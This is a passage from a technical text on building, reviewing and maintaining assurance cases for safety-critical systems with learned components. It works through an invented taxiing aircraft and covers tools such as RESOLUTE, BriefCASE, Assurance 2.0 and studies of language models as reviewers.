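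The taxiing rules contain two less obvious mistakes. First, `safe_taxi` covers only some of the five premises that the induction proof needs. It has no claim about the environment, for instance, so every line passes even if the permitted conditions include slush that lengthens the stopping distance. Second, `reach` follows only connections. If the network and the steering software share unprotected memory, the network could overwrite a steering command, and the tree would not change. If the team notices this gap, it could close it by adding `memory_protected` to the architecture rule.

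Published rules have similar problems. Ellison, Householder and colleagues (2015), in *Extending AADL for Security Design Assurance of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used RESOLUTE on a model of a car's electronics. They aimed to catch weaknesses in the design like the one that had let hackers disable a car's brakes through its entertainment system. One rule gives components a trust level of 0, 1 or 2 and requires the sender's level to be no higher than the receiver's, but the comment above the rule states the opposite condition.

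The direction coded in the rule suits secrets, which should go only to components with at least as much trust as the sender, but it is backwards for tampering. If the entertainment system has level 0 and the brakes have level 2, the rule allows a connection from the entertainment system to the brakes, which is the route the hackers used. A second rule, which requires connected components to belong to the same group, could still catch this connection. Both rules skip any component without the relevant label, so an unlabelled component cannot fail either check.

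A failed check also needs interpretation. Two other rules in the same work require data at an output port to be labelled "write" and data at an input port to be labelled "read". But the label belongs to the data type, and a sensor and the component that reads it normally use the same type for the same signal. Vehicle speed, for example, would need both labels, but the rules allow only one, so they would reject even a correct connection. Ellison and colleagues report that both checks failed on their example and conclude that the example was too small to specify the whole system adequately.

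Santos, Suloglu and colleagues, in *A Methodological Approach to Verify Architecture Resiliency*, had better results with labels that describe what each component does. They modelled a lunar robot based on material from NASA and gave its components roles such as "resource" and "authorizer". Their rules refer only to roles, so other projects can reuse them. RESOLUTE found three weaknesses:

- The operator panel could send commands to the control system without authorization.
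- The data logger received nothing from the component that regulates the actuators.
- The cameras sent a signal every 20 seconds to show that they were working, but the receiver checked every 10 seconds.

The first is the same kind of fault as the direct link in the taxiing model. The third is harder to interpret, because the model also allows the receiver to tolerate 20 seconds of silence, which the printed rule does not take into account. The rule also searches for the receiver among the components that send the signal, which looks like a mistake. An error of that kind would make a good design fail, which would prompt someone to investigate, so it is less dangerous than an error that lets a bad design pass unnoticed.

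Teams can test their rules much as they test software, by breaking the model on purpose. The direct link is one test of the taxiing rules. Teams could also remove the monitor's connection, delete a memory assignment or raise the threshold to 7 metres. If all the lines still pass after a change that would endanger the aircraft, the rules have a gap. These tests cannot find a gap that nobody thinks to test for, but they take little effort, and the tool can repeat them whenever the rules change.

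### Strategies that come with the design change

Engineers do not have to write every rule themselves. In BriefCASE, the AADL toolset for protecting aircraft from cyberattack, the assurance case grows along with the design.

The process starts with tools that examine the model and propose security requirements. An engineer accepts each requirement or records a reason for leaving it out. Each accepted requirement enters the model as a RESOLUTE goal, marked undeveloped, so the assurance case fails at first. The engineer then chooses a transformation, which is BriefCASE's term for a standard design change such as adding a filter. When BriefCASE inserts the filter, it also adds a strategy called `add_filter` under the goal, with the four subclaims from the previous section. The goal passes only when RESOLUTE finds support for all four.

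The inserted text is meant to record what changed in the model and why, and to link this to the evidence (Cofer, 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*). This is better than writing the argument at the end of a project, when people may have forgotten why a filter is there.

A ready-made strategy covers only the uses it was designed for. BriefCASE can insert a monitor and a switch, but the switch only blocks messages when the monitor raises an alarm. On the taxiing aircraft, blocking the network's commands would leave the aircraft rolling with nothing to brake it. None of the transformations that Cofer and colleagues list adds a backup function. A team working on the taxiing system could use the inserted strategies for parts of the detection and architecture claims, but it would have to design the backup and write the intervention argument itself.

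In a test on a surveillance drone, a separate evaluation team developed attacks on the original design, and Collins then used BriefCASE to harden it. The attacks included malformed messages from the ground station and a malicious flight planner that sent the drone into forbidden zones. *Briefcase Full of Proofs* (Cofer, 2021) reports that the attacks no longer worked on the hardened version. This is good evidence that the hardened drone resists those attacks, but weaker evidence that it would resist an attacker who had studied it, because the evaluation team developed its attacks on the unprotected design.

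The harder test of usability was a project on the avionics of the CH-47F, a large military transport helicopter. Product engineers at Collins, who had no experience of formal methods, did most of the work. They had to connect wireless tablets for pilots and soldiers to the cockpit network without giving attackers a way in. They modelled the existing system in AADL, ran the tools that propose requirements, and added filters, monitors and a check that each tablet was running trustworthy software. One set of monitors checked the traffic data for false aircraft positions.

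Cofer and colleagues report several difficulties:

- The engineers could not express everything they wanted in the specification language, and the documentation was incomplete. The researchers improved the tools in response.
- The more complex monitors needed more processing time than the engineers had estimated, so they had to spend time making them faster.
- The engineers had to write the network adapters and proxies by hand, because commercial networking technology was too complicated for the tools to generate that code.
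- Poor documentation and unstable hardware slowed work on the tablets.

The engineers still finished the demonstration system on time and within budget. The research team helped them write the contracts, so the project does not show that they could have managed alone. It was also a laboratory proof of concept, reported by the people who built the tools, with no comparable team using conventional methods. It does suggest that engineers can learn to use a generated assurance case without first training in formal logic.

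### RESOLUTE and its alternatives

RESOLUTE suits a team that already has an AADL model and expects it to change. A team without a model would have to build one first, and other tools may suit it better.

The Evidential Tool Bus is the tool closest to RESOLUTE. Gacek and colleagues describe its logic as very similar to RESOLUTE's, but it is not tied to any model of the system. It focuses on running many analysis tools across several computers and recording which tool produced which result. It uses timestamps to rerun only out-of-date analyses. RESOLUTE's simpler approach can be slow. If 30 claims each call a two-minute analysis, a full check takes an hour.

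AdvoCATE, from NASA's Ames Research Center, gives more support to people who write and manage the argument themselves. NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020) describes an assurance case as an auditable record of safety risks, a broader purpose than checking a design. In 2014, Gacek and colleagues noted that AdvoCATE offered editing, diagrams and some reasoning about arguments but had no link to an architecture model. SCSC still listed it among GSN tools in May 2025.

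Two other tools work from models. VERDICT, from General Electric's research division, analyses AADL designs for vulnerabilities to cyberattack. ACCESS, from a group that includes researchers at the University of York, links an assurance case to engineering models in several formats.

| Tool | What it reads | What it checks | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESOLUTE | Rules and an AADL model | Whether the claims follow from the rules and the model | The design is in AADL and changes often. |
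| Evidential Tool Bus | Rules and the results of many analysis tools | Whether the results support a claim, and which are out of date | The analyses are slow or run on several computers. |
| AdvoCATE | Arguments and safety information that people enter | Mainly the argument itself | People write most of the argument by hand. |
| VERDICT | An AADL model with security labels | Whether the design's defences deal with known kinds of attack | Cyberattack is the main concern. |
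| ACCESS | An assurance case and the models it refers to | Whether those models still support the claims | The project uses several modelling languages. |

A team can combine these tools, since RESOLUTE can export a finished assurance case for use elsewhere. The exported copy no longer depends on the AADL model, which is convenient for a regulator who needs a fixed document to examine. But the copy will still show ticks if somebody later adds a direct link to the steering in the model.

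## Reviewing the argument and deciding whether to accept it

With RESOLUTE, people still have to judge whether the rules are sound and the evidence is good. A reviewer looks for weaknesses, and an approver, such as an aviation authority, decides whether the system may operate. Both usually know less about the system than the author does. SCSC reports that reviewers often have to extract the argument from the documents before they can assess it. Their early comments then tend to be about presentation, and weak reasoning can remain after several rounds of review.

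### A procedure for the reviewer

SCSC describes a staged review with four steps, followed by an audit of the evidence. The procedure below covers the same ground in a slightly different order:

1. Understand the claims. Restate each one in plain words, and note where it applies and what observation would refute it.
2. Check the structure. Follow every branch down to its evidence, looking for loops, unsupported claims and evidence with no clear purpose.
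3. Test each inference. Suppose that everything below a claim is true, and try to describe a situation in which the claim is still false.
4. Test each piece of evidence. Open the report itself and check that it concerns the same version, the same conditions and the same quantity as the claim.
5. Look for what is missing, such as failed tests, incident reports and hazards that nobody listed.

The review gets harder as it goes on. A program can do much of the structural check, but the later steps require knowledge of the system and its surroundings. SCSC advises reviewers to stop when a step goes badly, since an argument may look weak only because its author expressed it poorly.

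SCSC also gives reviewers terms for weak inferences. An argument lacks coverage if it deals with only some of the hazards in the claim. It has a dependency problem if two lines of support rely on the same flawed model. Its evidence is indirect if it shows how a team worked but the claim is about what the team built. SCSC recommends naming the specific problem, since an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

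### Five faults in a taxiing argument

The argument below contains five deliberate faults. In this version of the invented aircraft, the only monitor finds the painted centreline using conventional computer vision. The permitted conditions, C2, include wet pavement, low sun and speeds up to 10 metres per second. The claims about the switch, the connections and sideways drift are sound, so the table omits them.

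| Claim | Text | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | While the taxiing system has control, in the conditions in C2, the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centreline. | G2, G3, G4, G5 |
| G2 | The monitor's estimate is within 1.5 m of the true offset. | G6 |
| G3 | No single failure can mislead both the network and the monitor. | Records showing that separate teams wrote the two programs |
| G4 | The monitor's code trips at every estimate of 6.0 m or more. | AGREE report |
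| G5 | From any offset up to 8 m, braking stops the aircraft within 2 m of further drift. | Report on 40 braking runs, with a largest drift of 0.6 m |
| G6 | The network's position log, which served as the reference for testing the monitor, is accurate. | G7 |
| G7 | The monitor measures position dependably, and its readings match the log. | Comparison of the readings with the log over 200 hours |

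*Circular support.* Restated in plain words, the team's claims are that the monitor is accurate because it matches the log, and that the log is accurate because it matches the monitor. The reviewer finds the loop by restating the claims this way. A program that searches for loops will miss it because G7 is a separate node with its own wording. The 200 hours of data show only that the monitor and the log agree, which they would also do if both were wrong by 3 metres in the same direction. The team needs to compare the monitor with a surveyed track.

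To test the inference to G3, the reviewer assumes that separate teams wrote the programs and asks whether a single failure could still cause errors in both. The AADL model shows that both programs read the same nose camera, so a smear on the lens could affect both, even though separate teams are less likely to make the same programming mistakes.

An AGREE proof about the model does not show that the monitor's code is correct, because AGREE assumes the monitor's guarantee without examining the code. If the programmer forgot to take the absolute value of the offset, the monitor would trip for drifts to the right but never for drifts to the left, and the AGREE proof would still be valid. G4 therefore needs a proof about the code, or code review and testing.

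*Evidence from other conditions.* The braking report appears to leave a comfortable margin, but the runs took place on dry pavement at 5 metres per second. Drift while stopping grows with the square of the speed, so at 10 metres per second and the same angle it would be

$$0.6 \times \left(\tfrac{10}{5}\right)^2 = 2.4 \text{ metres.}$$

If wet pavement cuts braking by a third, the figure rises to 3.6 metres. The report is therefore evidence against G5. The team could lower the top speed to 7 metres per second, where the same calculation gives about 1.8 metres on wet pavement, and confirm that figure with trials.

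The reviewer asks for the original test log and finds 41 runs, not the 40 reported. In each of the 40, a driver steered away from the centreline until the monitor tripped and the brakes came on. In the missing run, low sun dazzled the camera, the monitor never tripped, and the driver braked by hand. It was reasonable to leave this run out of the report, because it produced no stopping distance to measure. But the run is direct evidence against G2, and the case should have included it there.

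SCSC distinguishes two ways a new fact can damage an argument. A rebutting fact supports the opposite conclusion, as the missing run does for G2. An undercutting fact breaks the link between a premise and a conclusion. In SCSC's example, a driver travelling at 80 miles per hour seems to be breaking the speed limit until somebody points out that the road is private. The shared camera undercuts G3 in the same way, because the records about the two teams are true but no longer support the claim.

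### Recording doubts in Assurance 2.0

A reviewer's comment can disappear once the author has answered it, and the next reviewer may have to rediscover the problem. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing assurance cases, keeps such doubts in the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how this works in the method's software, Clarissa/asce.

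A reviewer can attach a doubt to any claim, reasoning step or piece of evidence. The doubt can be as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody then investigates and either dismisses it or sharpens it into a specific defeater with its own supporting argument. Until they resolve it, the software treats the doubted item and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so one open doubt can keep the whole case from closing.

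Suppose a reviewer of the taxiing argument writes, "Low sun can blind the monitor and the network at the same time." The missing run and the shared camera support this objection, so the defeater is sustained and the team has to change the system or the argument. The team adds a satellite monitor with its own antenna, then marks the defeater as addressed and keeps it in the case with a note explaining the original problem.

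Another reviewer objects that a hangar could block the satellite signal while the sun blinds the camera. The team can refute this by attaching a second defeater to the first, supported by a survey showing that no building on the permitted taxiways blocks reception. The second defeater has to add new information, because merely denying the objection would only repeat the original claim.

A third doubt may be correct but unimportant. A bird could damage the antenna during the few minutes when the sun is low enough to blind the camera. The team can accept this as a residual risk if it judges the risk small enough and justifies the decision. Without a justification, the team could label any unsolved problem a residual risk.

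In Clarissa/ASCE, a reasoning step counts as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer this to having reviewers tick a box, because a defeater records the reason for the objection. But an argument that ten experts examined and found nothing wrong with looks the same as one nobody read. A team that uses this method should also record who reviewed each step.

Some people prefer to build the whole case by eliminative argumentation, in which they list the reasons the top claim could be false (defeaters) and refute each one. This discourages authors from looking only for supporting evidence, but it depends on the quality of the list. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, question how different the two are, since some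 published defeaters are ordinary failures such as a loss of power. If hazard analysis would have found them anyway, a separate search may not improve safety enough to justify its cost.

### Checking meaning with s(CASP)

Software that reviews assurance cases mostly checks their structure. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes such software's support for analysing content and evidence as limited. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) aims to automate some of that analysis for cases written in Assurance 2.0.

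The author of a case first breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. For example, "the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" has the software as its object and fitness for purpose as its property. (ArduCopter is open-source autopilot software for drones.) The authoring tool translates the whole case into a logic program, and a reasoning program called s(CASP) searches it for six kinds of problem:

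- The top claim does not follow, or a defeater is still open.
- Somebody has applied a reusable piece of argument incorrectly.
- Two reusable pieces conflict with each other.
- Two statements contradict each other, for example "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks".
- A claim lacks some of the support that the rules require.
- One item lacks a property that every item of its type should have.

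In the ArduCopter case, s(CASP) found that the security assessment had no record that its process was complete, although the rules required one. s(CASP) gives a readable explanation with each result, so an engineer can see which missing statement caused the failure.

This method could catch the braking fault in the taxiing argument if somebody entered the report's environment as "dry, 5 metres per second" and the claim's as "wet or dry, up to 10", and wrote a rule requiring the two to match. If the author typed "permitted conditions" for both, the check would pass. It would also miss the omitted braking run, because the case doesn't mention that run.

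Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, but give no figures for how many faults the method finds or misses. People still have to write the rules, and writing rules about adequate evidence requires a good understanding of the system. The effort is easier to justify for a large case that will go through many versions.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

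Language models can draft an argument or suggest defeaters in seconds, but published studies give little reason to rely on them. Graydon and Lehman of NASA found 14 works on such uses. Eight evaluated how well the models performed, and Graydon and Lehman judged that none showed that the approach works. Some studies tested only a model's knowledge of notation. Others tested whether a model could reproduce published arguments, which might already have been in its training data.

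Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested language models as reviewers. Four models assessed four assurance cases against SCSC's four review steps, with three prompt styles and five repetitions, producing 960 reviews. The models performed best when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 1.95 with that prompt and 2.92 with a basic one, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful its reviews were.

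Yu and colleagues measured how closely the models' scores for the quality of the cases agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so agreement was close to chance and a second model's score provided almost no confirmation of the first.

Some of the models' mistakes were basic. One case, for a medical infusion pump, used the label G3 for two different goals. Only one of those goals lacked support, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. All four models sometimes missed goals marked as undeveloped, which an ordinary program can find every time. The cases had no agreed list of faults, so the study cannot show what share of the serious faults the models missed.

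Human experts disagree too, as Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, found when they analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 generated defeaters. The experts had scored how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where, and why. Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

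Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For the "why" part of the defeaters about a car's cruise control, the experts agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%, while chance would give about 57%. Kappa was therefore about −0.02. The highest kappa for any part was 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no false identifications and no misses. But the training used defeaters on which the experts had agreed, so a high score shows that the program can reproduce the experts' judgements, but not that those judgements were right.

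In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared cases generated by GPT-4o with human-written ones. On two datasets, they matched 75% and 99% of the human-written nodes to generated nodes, but the F1 scores for the links between nodes were 0.50 and 0.18. They conclude that GPT-4o reproduces content more reliably than structure.

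The evidence about content is weaker than it appears from those percentages. The matching formula sets no minimum similarity between nodes, so a model could score well just by writing enough of them. The average text similarity was only about 0.04 to 0.10. The links also came from a separate request to GPT-4o, because the original datasets contained only the text of the nodes.

All of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do much better. A useful test would plant known faults in realistic cases, as in the taxiing argument, and count the faults each model finds and the false alarms it raises. The test should include people working with a checklist, since Graydon and Lehman suggest that checklists might provide some of the same benefit. It should also measure how well people supervise the models, because checking a fluent draft is a different task from writing one.

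For now, a language model seems most useful for suggesting doubts that a person then investigates. A reviewer should give no weight to a model's failure to find a fault, because a false approval could let a dangerous system into service, whereas a mistaken doubt only takes some time to check.

### How much confidence do twenty good claims give?

Suppose the taxiing argument has twenty leaf claims and the approver is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all twenty are true is

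$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

If the approver has 99% confidence in each of twenty claims but can't assume they are independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most 20 × 1%, so the chance that all are true is at least 80%. It could be as high as 99% if the same circumstances would make all twenty false. To guarantee 99% overall without assuming independence, the approver would need 99.95% confidence in each claim.

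If the top claim follows logically from the leaf claims, it is at least as probable as all of them being true together. This bound doesn't account for a claim that the author forgot. If the leaf claims have an 80% chance of all being true, an approver who sees a 10% chance of such a gap can guarantee only a 70% probability for the top claim.

Confidence in a claim is also different from the failure rate stated in the claim. Suppose the top claim is that the aircraft leaves its limits at most once in a million hours, and the approver is 82% confident in it. If the other 18% represents the possibility of a flaw that causes an excursion every thousand hours, the expected rate is

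$$0.82 \times 10^{-6} + 0.18 \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour.}$$

That is about 180 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Improving the claimed rate to one in ten million hours would barely change the result, but halving the doubt would almost halve it.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for combining judgements about evidence into one confidence figure. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They found that proposers usually supported a formula with an example that gave a plausible answer, not with an experiment or a historical study, and they showed that the formulas could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the formulas need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

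A formula for combining confidence in separate claims can mislead. Suppose an approver averages the confidence in twenty claims, with 100% for nineteen of them and 0% for the claim that the brakes work. The average is 95%, although the aircraft cannot stop. Multiplying gives 0%, which is the right answer here, but it lets an author raise the score by deleting a doubtful claim. It can also lower the score of a more careful argument. If the author replaces one claim at 99% with four more detailed claims at 99% each, their product is only 96%, although the aircraft is the same.

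One reply is that people should calculate confidence only after reviewers accept the argument's logic, so that a missing claim or broken inference stops the review before anyone produces a number. Assurance 2.0 follows a similar principle. Murugesan and colleagues explain that it considers the positive argument, the defeaters and the residual doubts separately instead of reducing confidence to a single measurement. Another reply is that even rough numbers can show where more evidence would help most.

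Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains where the 99% comes from. A team can derive a confidence level for a monitor's miss rate from independent trials, but for a claim such as "the hazard list is complete", the number is usually someone's opinion. The calculation is still useful as a warning that small doubts add up, but an approver should not accept a system just because its score passes a threshold.

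### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. Many involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

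The Nimrod safety case shows that an assurance case can do harm if it gives people unjustified confidence. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping the method but renaming the documents "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and more the work of the people who operate the system. The name matters because an author asked to show that an aircraft is safe may look for different facts from one asked to describe how it could fail.

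Evidence for the benefits of assurance cases is mostly indirect. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) drew on more than 50 published sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners to set out seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each. Such research can show how a case might help, for example by exposing a missing test, but it cannot measure how many accidents assurance cases prevent.

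The effect of assurance cases on serious accidents would be hard to measure, because such accidents are rare in the industries that use assurance cases and those industries have many other safety practices. An easier experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same faulty design, one with an assurance case and one with conventional documents, and count the faults each group found. Until there are more results of that kind, the best reason to use an assurance case is that it exposes the reasoning to criticism, so it provides little protection if nobody criticises it.

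### What approvers accept

An approver can limit how a system operates instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. In the taxiing example, the approver might permit speeds up to 5 metres per second on dry pavement once the team has fixed the monitor, and defer a decision on wet pavement until the new braking trials are complete. However, a conclusion can be too narrow to be useful, as in SCSC's example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays.

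The approver also has to decide whether the argument satisfies the applicable rules. Rowanhill and colleagues examined this for MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Those criteria assume that engineers can verify the controller ($C_v$) and the vehicle ($V_v$), and conclude from this that the vehicle has the required safety properties ($V_p$). With a command filter, the reasoning becomes

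$$C'_v \wedge R_v \wedge V'_v \;\therefore\; V_p.$$

Here $R_v$ stands for the verified properties of the filter. $C'_v$ and $V'_v$ are properties of the controller and vehicle that may be easier to verify than the original ones. An assurance case is the argument that these properties are enough.

In the two sections of the handbook that they studied, Rowanhill and colleagues found two criteria that a complex neural network could not easily meet by the usual methods:

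- Criterion 14.3.3 concerns evaluating software to eliminate hazardous events. The filter argument satisfies it only in part, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent.
- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying all of the system's functions. Rowanhill and colleagues see no such limitation here.

The stated total is 51 pieces of evidence for the arguments, although the breakdown by type adds up to 55. Proofs and other mathematical analyses are the largest group, with 11. The argument also relies on the vehicle carrying out the filter's commands correctly, so a failed actuator needs separate treatment. The work is a proposal and does not represent the US government's official position. It shows how an applicant could argue for compliance, but not that an authority has accepted the argument.

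NASA researchers have also helped develop the Overarching Properties, which offer a more general way to argue for approval. An applicant has to show three things:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

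Innocuity is the hardest of the Overarching Properties to show for a neural network, but with run-time assurance the applicant can instead show that the rest of the system keeps the effects of any unexpected behavior within limits. The ArduCopter case uses the Overarching Properties and includes a separate claim that people are exploring them as a means of compliance. A team that wants to rely on them should therefore get the authority's agreement early.

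Guidance for the learned component itself is still being developed. In 2023, Cofer outlined a draft standard, AS6983, from a joint committee of the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE. Under the draft, developers manage the training data, verify the trained model, implement it in software or hardware, and check that the implementation preserves the verified properties. Model verification covers new inputs between the training examples, inputs with small disturbances, and inputs near the edge of the permitted conditions. The committee later changed the document's designation to ARP6983, with ED-324 as the EUROCAE number.

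The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved from informal guidance towards rules. It issued a concept paper for comment in February 2023 and a second issue of its guidance in 2024. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, for consultation. The proposal could change before adoption, so an applicant needs to agree with the authority which documents and editions apply.

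In 2023, Cofer expected the first approvals to be for networks whose failure would have only minor effects, or for small networks with a few numerical inputs. A camera network that steers an aircraft is neither, so the taxiing team would still have good reason to base its safety argument on the monitor, the switch and the brakes.

Interest in safety cases now extends to AI model development. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. These runs produce the most capable models. Anyone deciding whether to approve such a case would need a precise top claim, access to unfavourable evidence and the authority to reject the case.

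## Keeping the argument true as the system changes

An approver accepts an argument about one version of an aircraft, based on particular trials, for particular airports. A claim in that argument can later become false, even though its wording hasn't changed, if engineers replace a part, a laboratory finds a fault in its measuring equipment, or an airport builds a hangar.

| What changes | Example | Who or what can notice | What the team has to redo |
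|---|---|---|---|
| The design | A new satellite receiver | The engineer who makes the change, and checks on the model if the model includes the part | Every claim that relies on the part |
| The evidence | An error in the survey behind the accuracy trials | The people who own the equipment, or a reviewer | The calculation if the raw data exist, otherwise the trials |
| The operating environment | A hangar that blocks satellite signals | Monitors in service, and airport staff | The assumptions about the place, and often the operating limits |

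Teams mostly keep the argument up to date by hand. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite a literature review that found this manual work costly and error-prone. The review also found that methods for working out what a change affects tend to be too pessimistic.

### A retrained network and a new receiver

Suppose the team retrains the invented taxiing aircraft's network on more images without changing its size, inputs or outputs. Some months later, the team replaces the satellite receiver. The table shows how each change affects the leaf claims.

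| Leaf claim | After retraining | After the new receiver |
|---|---|---|
| The monitored condition covers the hazard. | Stands | Redo if the antenna moves |
| The estimate's error stays within its bound. | Stands | Redo |
| The alarm comes early enough. | Stands | Redo |
| The monitor's code implements the trip condition. | Stands | Check the new driver software |
| The monitor's inputs are trustworthy. | Stands | Redo |
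| The switch acts on every alarm within its deadline. | Stands | Stands |
| The backup is available and works as designed. | Stands | Stands |
| The backup succeeds from every state in which the switch may call on it. | Stands | Stands |
| Returning control is safe. | Check | Redo |
| The contracts together imply the top claim. | Stands | Rerun AGREE |
| The network has no bypass. | Stands | Rerun the search |
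| Sideways drift stays at or below 1 m/s whatever the network commands. | Stands | Stands |

Eleven of the twelve claims still hold after the retraining because the proof assumes nothing about the network. The twelfth is affected if the aircraft has a monitor, like the one at Collins, that compares camera images with the training data before the network resumes. That monitor needs updating too, because the training data have changed. If the new network were larger, the team would also have to repeat the monitor's timing measurements, because the monitor and the network share a processor.

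Retraining can make the aircraft less safe even if all these claims remain true. Suppose the monitor misses 1 dangerous drift in 1,000, and the old network causes such a drift once in 1,000 hours. The aircraft then has an undetected drift once in a million hours. If the new network handles one surface badly and drifts once in 100 hours, and the monitor still misses 1 drift in 1,000, the aircraft has an undetected drift once in 100,000 hours. An argument that gives failure rates per hour therefore does assume a drift rate for the network, and the team has to measure the new network's rate before it reuses the old figures.

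The new receiver looks like an improvement, since its supplier promises an error of at most 1.0 metre instead of 1.5. An engineer might raise the trip threshold from 6.0 to 6.5 metres. But suppose this receiver averages its last second of readings. The aircraft can drift 0.5 metres during the half-second lag, so it could stop at

$$6.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 10.5 \text{ metres.}$$

The highest safe threshold is still 6.0 metres. The team does not have to repeat the braking trials, because the brakes work the same way whichever receiver triggers them.

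### What RESOLUTE catches and what it misses

Rerunning RESOLUTE will detect a new connection that bypasses the switch, a missing alarm connection, or a stored error that pushes the total past 10 metres. The new receiver will go undetected because it is not among the five components in the taxiing model. Unless somebody edits the stored error, RESOLUTE will produce the same tree, with a tick beside accuracy trials that used the old receiver.

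The rule behind that tick only looks for the report's name in a list. A stricter version, again an illustration that nobody has run, would compare versions:

```
evidence(x : component, item : string) <=
  ** "A reviewer accepted the " item " for this build of " x **
  member(item, property(x, Taxi::Accepted))
    and property(x, Taxi::TestedBuild) = property(x, Taxi::Build)
```

`Build` identifies the current version, and `TestedBuild` identifies the version in the report. For the monitor, both must cover the receiver as well as the software. The tool that assembles each release should fill in `Build` automatically, because an engineer who forgets to update the report may also forget to update the version number.

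This rule has the opposite weakness. Correcting a spelling mistake in a code comment creates a new build, so weeks of trials lose their tick even though they are still good. Someone then has to decide whether the old trials apply and record the reason.

Evidence can also fail when the aircraft has not changed. Suppose surveyors discover that the track used for the accuracy trials was 0.4 metres from its recorded position. The error bound could then be as large as 1.9 metres, which lowers the maximum threshold to 5.6 metres. If the team kept the raw readings, it can correct them and may recover the original bound. Without them, it must accept the lower threshold or repeat the trials. A fault in a model checker could similarly undermine every proof it produced, so the case should record the tool and version behind each result.

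### The York method for deciding what to monitor

Changes in the operating environment are the hardest to notice because nobody on the team makes them. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case to work out what to watch. Their method, from the University of York, has these steps:

1. Before the system enters service, take each claim, assumption, item of context and piece of evidence, and ask what foreseeable event could make it false.
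2. Write the answer as a challenge, which is a defeater that is not true yet, and name the counter-evidence that would show it had become true.
3. For each item of counter-evidence, specify what to monitor, how to judge it and what value triggers a response.
4. When a trigger occurs, examine every branch of the argument that it could affect. Then either record a reasoned rebuttal or act, for example by restricting where the system may operate.

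Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate this with a self-driving car that detects pedestrians. As well as sensors, their monitors include paperwork, such as a notice that somebody has modified the vehicle or a record showing that the camera was last calibrated more than six months ago.

One of their triggers is met when the fleet's rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles is more than 10% above the rate in tests. They chose 10% because the tests had comfortably exceeded the requirement, so the trigger would be met while the cars still satisfied it. But a 10% rise is hard to detect in a small count. If the tests predicted 5 misses per 1,000 miles, chance would produce 6 or more in about 38% of 1,000-mile periods. Distinguishing a real 10% rise from chance would take roughly 400 expected misses, or 80,000 miles. The operator also needs another way to learn of the misses, since a car has no record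 of a pedestrian it failed to detect.

Here is the method applied to two assumptions about the taxiing aircraft.

| | Satellite reception | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | No building beside the permitted taxiways blocks satellite signals. | On the permitted surfaces, full braking slows the aircraft by at least 2.5 m/s². |
| How it could become false | The airport builds a hangar or puts up a crane. | The tyres wear, or rubber builds up on the pavement. |
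| What to monitor | Construction notices, and the receiver's stated error along each taxiway | The braking rate in a weekly full stop on a wet taxiway |
| Trigger | A notice about a structure near a permitted taxiway, or a stated error above its bound at the same place on two taxis | Any result below 2.75 m/s² |

During the review, the reception assumption refuted the objection that a hangar could block the satellite signal while low sun blinds the camera. If the airport builds such a hangar, the objection applies again. The team can then remove that taxiway from the chart in C1 until it has another monitor for that stretch. Construction notices should warn the team before a hangar goes up, but a crane may arrive without notice, so the team also needs the receiver's log.

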